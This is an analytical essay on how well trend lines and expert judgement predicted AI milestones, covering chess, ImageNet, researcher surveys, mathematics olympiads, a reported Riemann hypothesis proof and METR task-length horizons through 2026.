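Suppose an analyst can start a trend line in any of three years, assume either a straight line or a constant yearly percentage, and choose between two human thresholds. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 forecasts. Suppose also that the method is worthless, so each forecast is equally likely to give any year in a 20-year range around the crossing. Three of those 20 years are within a year of the right date, which gives each forecast a 15% chance of success. If the 12 forecasts are independent, the chance that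 at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.85^12 = 86%

An analyst with this much freedom in each of four fields would find a matching forecast in all four 54% of the time, even with a method that had no predictive value.

Real choices give less freedom than this because they are correlated. Two trend lines that end at the same measurement will both be wrong if that measurement was unusual. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from two common rules. Under one, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under the other, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts had errors of the same sign and similar size, so an analyst would gain little by trying both rules.

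If the 12 forecasts form four groups of three, and the forecasts in each group always succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.85^4 = 48%. The chance of finding a match in all four fields falls from 54% to 5%. The average number of successes per field is still 1.8, but they come in threes, so one lucky result can look like strong confirmation from three matching curves.

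The hindcasts for the four fields show both the freedom and the clustering. Each count below covers hindcasts from several cut-off years, combined with different curves, rates or human scores where available.

| Field and event | Dates calculated | Within a year of the event | Earliest and latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 match | 9 | 3 | 1995 and 2002 |
| ImageNet, 2015 result | 8 | 6 | 2014 and 2029 |
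| Go, 2017 match | 7 | 1 or 2 | 2014 and never |
| Speech, 2016 claim | 18 | 3 | 2005 and 2064 |

At least one projected date matches in every field, but all three matches in speech assume that error falls by a quarter each year, a rate borrowed from ImageNet. All six ImageNet matches use data from 2012 or later, by which time a neural network had already won the contest. The nine chess dates lie close together partly because all the trend lines start from MacHack's rating and rise by 42 to 46 points a year. Even the worst chess date was only five years off, which is still impressive, but the nine dates are much weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be.

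### Testing every starting date

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review. Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. An analyst can do that by reading only sources from before the event and choosing the forecasting rule before looking at the results.

Farmer and Lafond applied one rule to the yearly costs of a large group of technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. At each point in a record, they calculated the average percentage change over the previous five years and extended it to every later year for which they had data. Forecasts up to 20 years ahead gave them 6,391 comparisons with real costs. Because they used every possible starting date, they could not select only the dates that produced accurate forecasts.

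They also derived a formula for the typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale:

typical error = K√(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of a typical yearly departure from the trend, τ is the number of years forecast ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more in longer forecasts. Actual forecast errors were larger than the formula implies because unusually good years tended to follow one another, as did bad ones, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction.

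For a technology that improves by 10% a year, the results imply that K is about 0.1. With the correction, a forecast ten years ahead would typically be wrong by about seven years of progress if it used five yearly changes, and by about five years if it used 16. The chess hindcasts based on data up to 1983 were at most three years off when forecasting 14 years ahead. Chess was unusually predictable by this standard, so it is a poor guide to how accurate trend extrapolation normally is.

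Their method did not remove every selection problem. They started with 66 technologies for which they could find data, then dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their full records, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the midpoint of those records could not have known which technologies to leave out. An equivalent study for AI would have to include fields where performance stalled, and few people keep careful records of those.

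The forecasts also overlap, so the 6,391 comparisons amount to far fewer independent tests. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by simulating thousands of cost histories to check how much their results could vary by chance. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that actual progress was slower than predicted, but they had much less data at that range.

Applying their rule to AI would often give no answer, because it needs five yearly changes and ImageNet had produced only four before Microsoft's software passed the human baseline. The rule also doesn't specify where to set the human threshold, since costs have no equivalent. Anyone who chooses a rule today for a crossing in 1997 or 2016 already knows roughly which rules would work. Borrowing a rule from another field reduces this problem, but only forecasts made before the event avoid it entirely.

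### When surprise is exaggerated

Quoting only the experts who were wrong creates the opposite error. Google's statement that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early fits the forecasts of Rémi Coulom and Nick Bostrom, but Hiroshi Yamashita's forecast put the top-ranked player's loss two years too early. A company announcing a breakthrough has an obvious reason to prefer a comparison with the later forecasts.

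Fairly accurate forecasters are also surprised sometimes. Fischhoff and Beyth's students were fairly accurate overall before Nixon's trips, yet they later believed that 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance had happened. One unexpected win for a machine is therefore weak evidence that its forecasters were incompetent.

A survey that records everyone's answers is harder to misuse, because its median doesn't depend on whose answer someone chooses to quote. In the Edmonton poll of 1989, Feng-hsiung Hsu's answer alone would make Deep Blue's win look three years late, while David Levy's would make it look 17 years early.

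## Forecasts recorded before the outcome, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, people have published enough forecasts to compare those based on judgement with those based on trend lines. Most forecasts of both kinds underestimated how fast AI would progress. The largest errors were in mathematics, where forecasters had no trend line to extend.

### Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. Respondents estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and at least 24 people considered each one. A milestone was feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not any laboratory tried.

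Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, put many of the same questions to another group in late 2019 and analysed 296 responses. They also found that AI had reached two of the 2016 milestones by January 2022. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in July 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari video games in March 2020.

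| Milestone | 2016 forecast, averaged probabilities | 2016 forecast, median curve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at poker | early 2020 | mid-2021 | July 2019 |
| Beating professional testers on all Atari games | spring 2025 | late 2033 | March 2020 |
| Beating the best players at Angry Birds | mid-2019 | mid-2020 | not by June 2022 |

Both forecast columns use the same answers. Each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the surveyors fitted a probability curve to them. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve, which gives extreme answers less influence. For Atari, the difference in method alone changes the forecast by more than eight years.

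The researchers surveyed in 2019 expected the Atari milestone by 2024, but DeepMind announced it five or six months after the survey. The researchers had some data to base their forecast on, since a program had already beaten professional testers on 47% of the games in 2015.

The researchers' 2016 answers implied that AI would reach about four milestones by January 2022, twice as many as it did, although a difference that small could be chance. Looking only at the milestones AI reached would make the researchers seem too pessimistic. The milestone they expected first was Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have been feasible but that no large company had tried. Whether AI reached the StarCraft II milestone, which they expected in mid-2022, depends on the threshold. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players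 on the European server in 2019, but it did not beat the very best players.

Other answers suggest that people were not firmly committed to these dates. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. A subset of them, asked the nearly equivalent question of when every occupation could be automated, answered 122 years. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between a person's dates for the milestones and their date for human-level AI. As in Roger Moore's speech surveys, most respondents were probably not extending a measured trend.

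### Theorems and olympiad medals

The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. They expected it to routinely come up with and prove theorems good enough for top journals in about 2059. By 2019, researchers' forecasts had moved 29 years closer for the contest and 12 years closer for the theorems.

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, each solving a well-known open problem. AI was therefore proving important theorems in large numbers about 33 years before the survey's date. But the manuscripts answered questions that mathematicians had already posed, so they don't meet the requirement to come up with the theorems. By August 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet on a similar question, according to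 Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. After an online discussion in March 2025, he had bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

Forecasters also underestimated AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding forecasting records. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

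Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had disagreed about AlphaGo, also forecast in early 2022 whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence for his general view, since both thought a gold medal unlikely.

In 2025 all the systems failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In July 2026 several got perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Systems that good would very probably also match the best Putnam entrants, about 24 years earlier than the 2016 forecast.

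### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

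The pooled forecast of users on the website Metaculus put the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. He thinks they really expected the proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

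Claude was no better at predicting its own success. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus forecast of a 50% chance by 2035 implies about 0.8% for any 40 days, assuming the same probability every day for nine years.

The Riemann Hypothesis says that the zeros lie on a particular line, and mathematicians had long known that they lie no more than 1/2 away from it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked, at a dinner the night before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised the person not to be sure, because AI had already reduced that limit to 3/8. This was a reason to allow for an early proof, but one improvement after more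 than a century was too little to extrapolate a date from.

The speed at which AI was solving other famous problems was a better guide, but people were still unprepared. Häggström had called the October release perhaps the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, yet he writes that the November announcement still came as a huge surprise.

The Riemann hypothesis is also a cleaner test than most of AI's mathematical results. Yudkowsky argues that with earlier results, people could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and they did so before anyone knew whether AI could solve it.

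Forecasters then revised other dates sharply. P versus NP is the central open problem of theoretical computer science. Within a week, the betting odds that someone would resolve it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction, but that the earlier odds were too low.

### Benchmarks with published scores

The 2022 tournament also covered three tests for which researchers had been publishing scores: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters put the chances of AI reaching the scores it later achieved at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively. Experts put them at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

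These three results and the olympiad medal would favour the experts by about 65 to one if they were independent, but all four depended on progress in similar language models, so they are much weaker evidence. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, either. The superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

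Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but the evidence doesn't show that it beat the algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute says the algorithm did well partly because the questions included slow-changing quantities and unlikely events. The result covers 38 questions on several subjects, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

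A later survey, run by the website AI Digest, covered only AI. Around the end of 2024 it began asking people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, an OpenAI model whose results some respondents did not yet take into account.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of the real one |
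|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

RE-Bench is the most relevant benchmark for dating AI's arrival at human level, because a score of 1 corresponds to human expert performance. At least half of the respondents expected AI to pass that level by the end of 2025, and it did, though the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. The respondents had a fixed human baseline and a recent machine score, and were forecasting only a year ahead.

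The respondents underestimated progress on four of the five tests, even though half of them expected AI to do every task better than people by 2030. Respondents who gave later dates were about as accurate as the rest.

Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because some respondents argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the curve of existing scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing results that might alarm people. David Levy had similarly set aside his own curve in the 1989 chess poll.

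SWE-Bench Verified was the only score respondents overestimated. Some had argued that companies were optimising their models for it and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments are broadly right and is puzzled that the final score was not higher.

Extending a trend underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

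### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The research organisation METR proposed a measure that can keep rising after scores on individual tests have reached their maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

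METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table extends GPT-5's horizon at each rate from 6 August 2025, when METR published it, to the dates when METR published the horizons of three later models. The 2026 measurements come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the December measurement comes from AXRP's *David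 Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

| Doubling time | 19 December 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 185 days | 3.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 135 days | 4.6 hours | 6.3 hours | 9.4 hours |
| Measured | 4.8 hours | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours |

The most recent rate gave almost exactly the right horizon for December, but only about half the horizon measured in February. A forecaster using it would have expected a 12-hour horizon in late June 2026, four months late, while one using the long-run rate would have expected it in late December, ten months late.

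METR revised its time horizon estimates in January 2026, using a new set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses the revised estimates to calculate that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Progress sped up instead. At tenfold a year, the horizon would have grown from 4.8 hours in December to about 12 hours in May, but METR's May measurement was at least 16 hours.

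A separate METR study of Anthropic offers a likely explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the study's finding that AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research. A forecaster could not have seen this acceleration in the August 2025 curve.

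The measurements are uncertain. METR first reported February's horizon as about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its analysis. It also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, that error would shift the date of reaching any given horizon by about five months.

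Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to models in the easier range should have overstated later progress, but horizons rose faster than the lines predicted.

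### From test tasks to real work

A time horizon doesn't itself define human level, so anyone predicting when AI will do a researcher's job has to decide which tasks represent that job and how long they take.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimated METR horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for the length of research tasks that AI completes at each company. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. The gap would take longer to close if Naam is right that the internal figures are growing more slowly.

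METR addressed part of this problem in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

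Progress on the software tasks METR measured was therefore faster than the trend lines implied, but progress on the research work that many readers wanted to predict could be slower. A forecaster who uses benchmark results to predict performance on real work needs evidence that the two improve together.

### Expected and actual waits

These forecasts covered very different lengths of time, so the table shows the expected wait divided by the actual wait. A ratio of 2 means the event came in half the expected time.

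| Forecast | Made in | Basis | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2016 | judgement | 3.6 years | 3.1 years | 1.2 |
| Atari | 2016 | judgement | 8.8 years | 3.8 years | 2.3 |
| Atari | 2019 | judgement | over 4 years | about 6 months | 8 or more |
| Publishable theorems, proofs only | 2016 | judgement | 43 years | 10 years | 4.2 |
| Riemann hypothesis | July 2026 | pooled judgement | over 13 years | 4 months | over 30 |
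| 12-hour software tasks | August 2025 | long-run trend | 503 days | 198 days | 2.5 |
| 12-hour software tasks | August 2025 | 2025 trend | 323 days | 198 days | 1.6 |

By this measure, the trend lines did not beat the researchers' forecast for poker, and only the faster one beat their 2016 forecast for Atari. The very large ratios all come from forecasts based on judgement. Two are for mathematics, where nobody had a trend line to extend, and the third is for a forecast made months before the event, when even a modest error produces a high ratio.

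The table also leaves out events that have not happened, such as the Angry Birds milestone, whose ratio had already fallen to about 0.5 by June 2022.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an attempt to combine the two methods. In early 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised the median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put a 20% chance on the horizon being below about 15 hours at the end of the year. In May, METR published a measurement of at least 16 hours.
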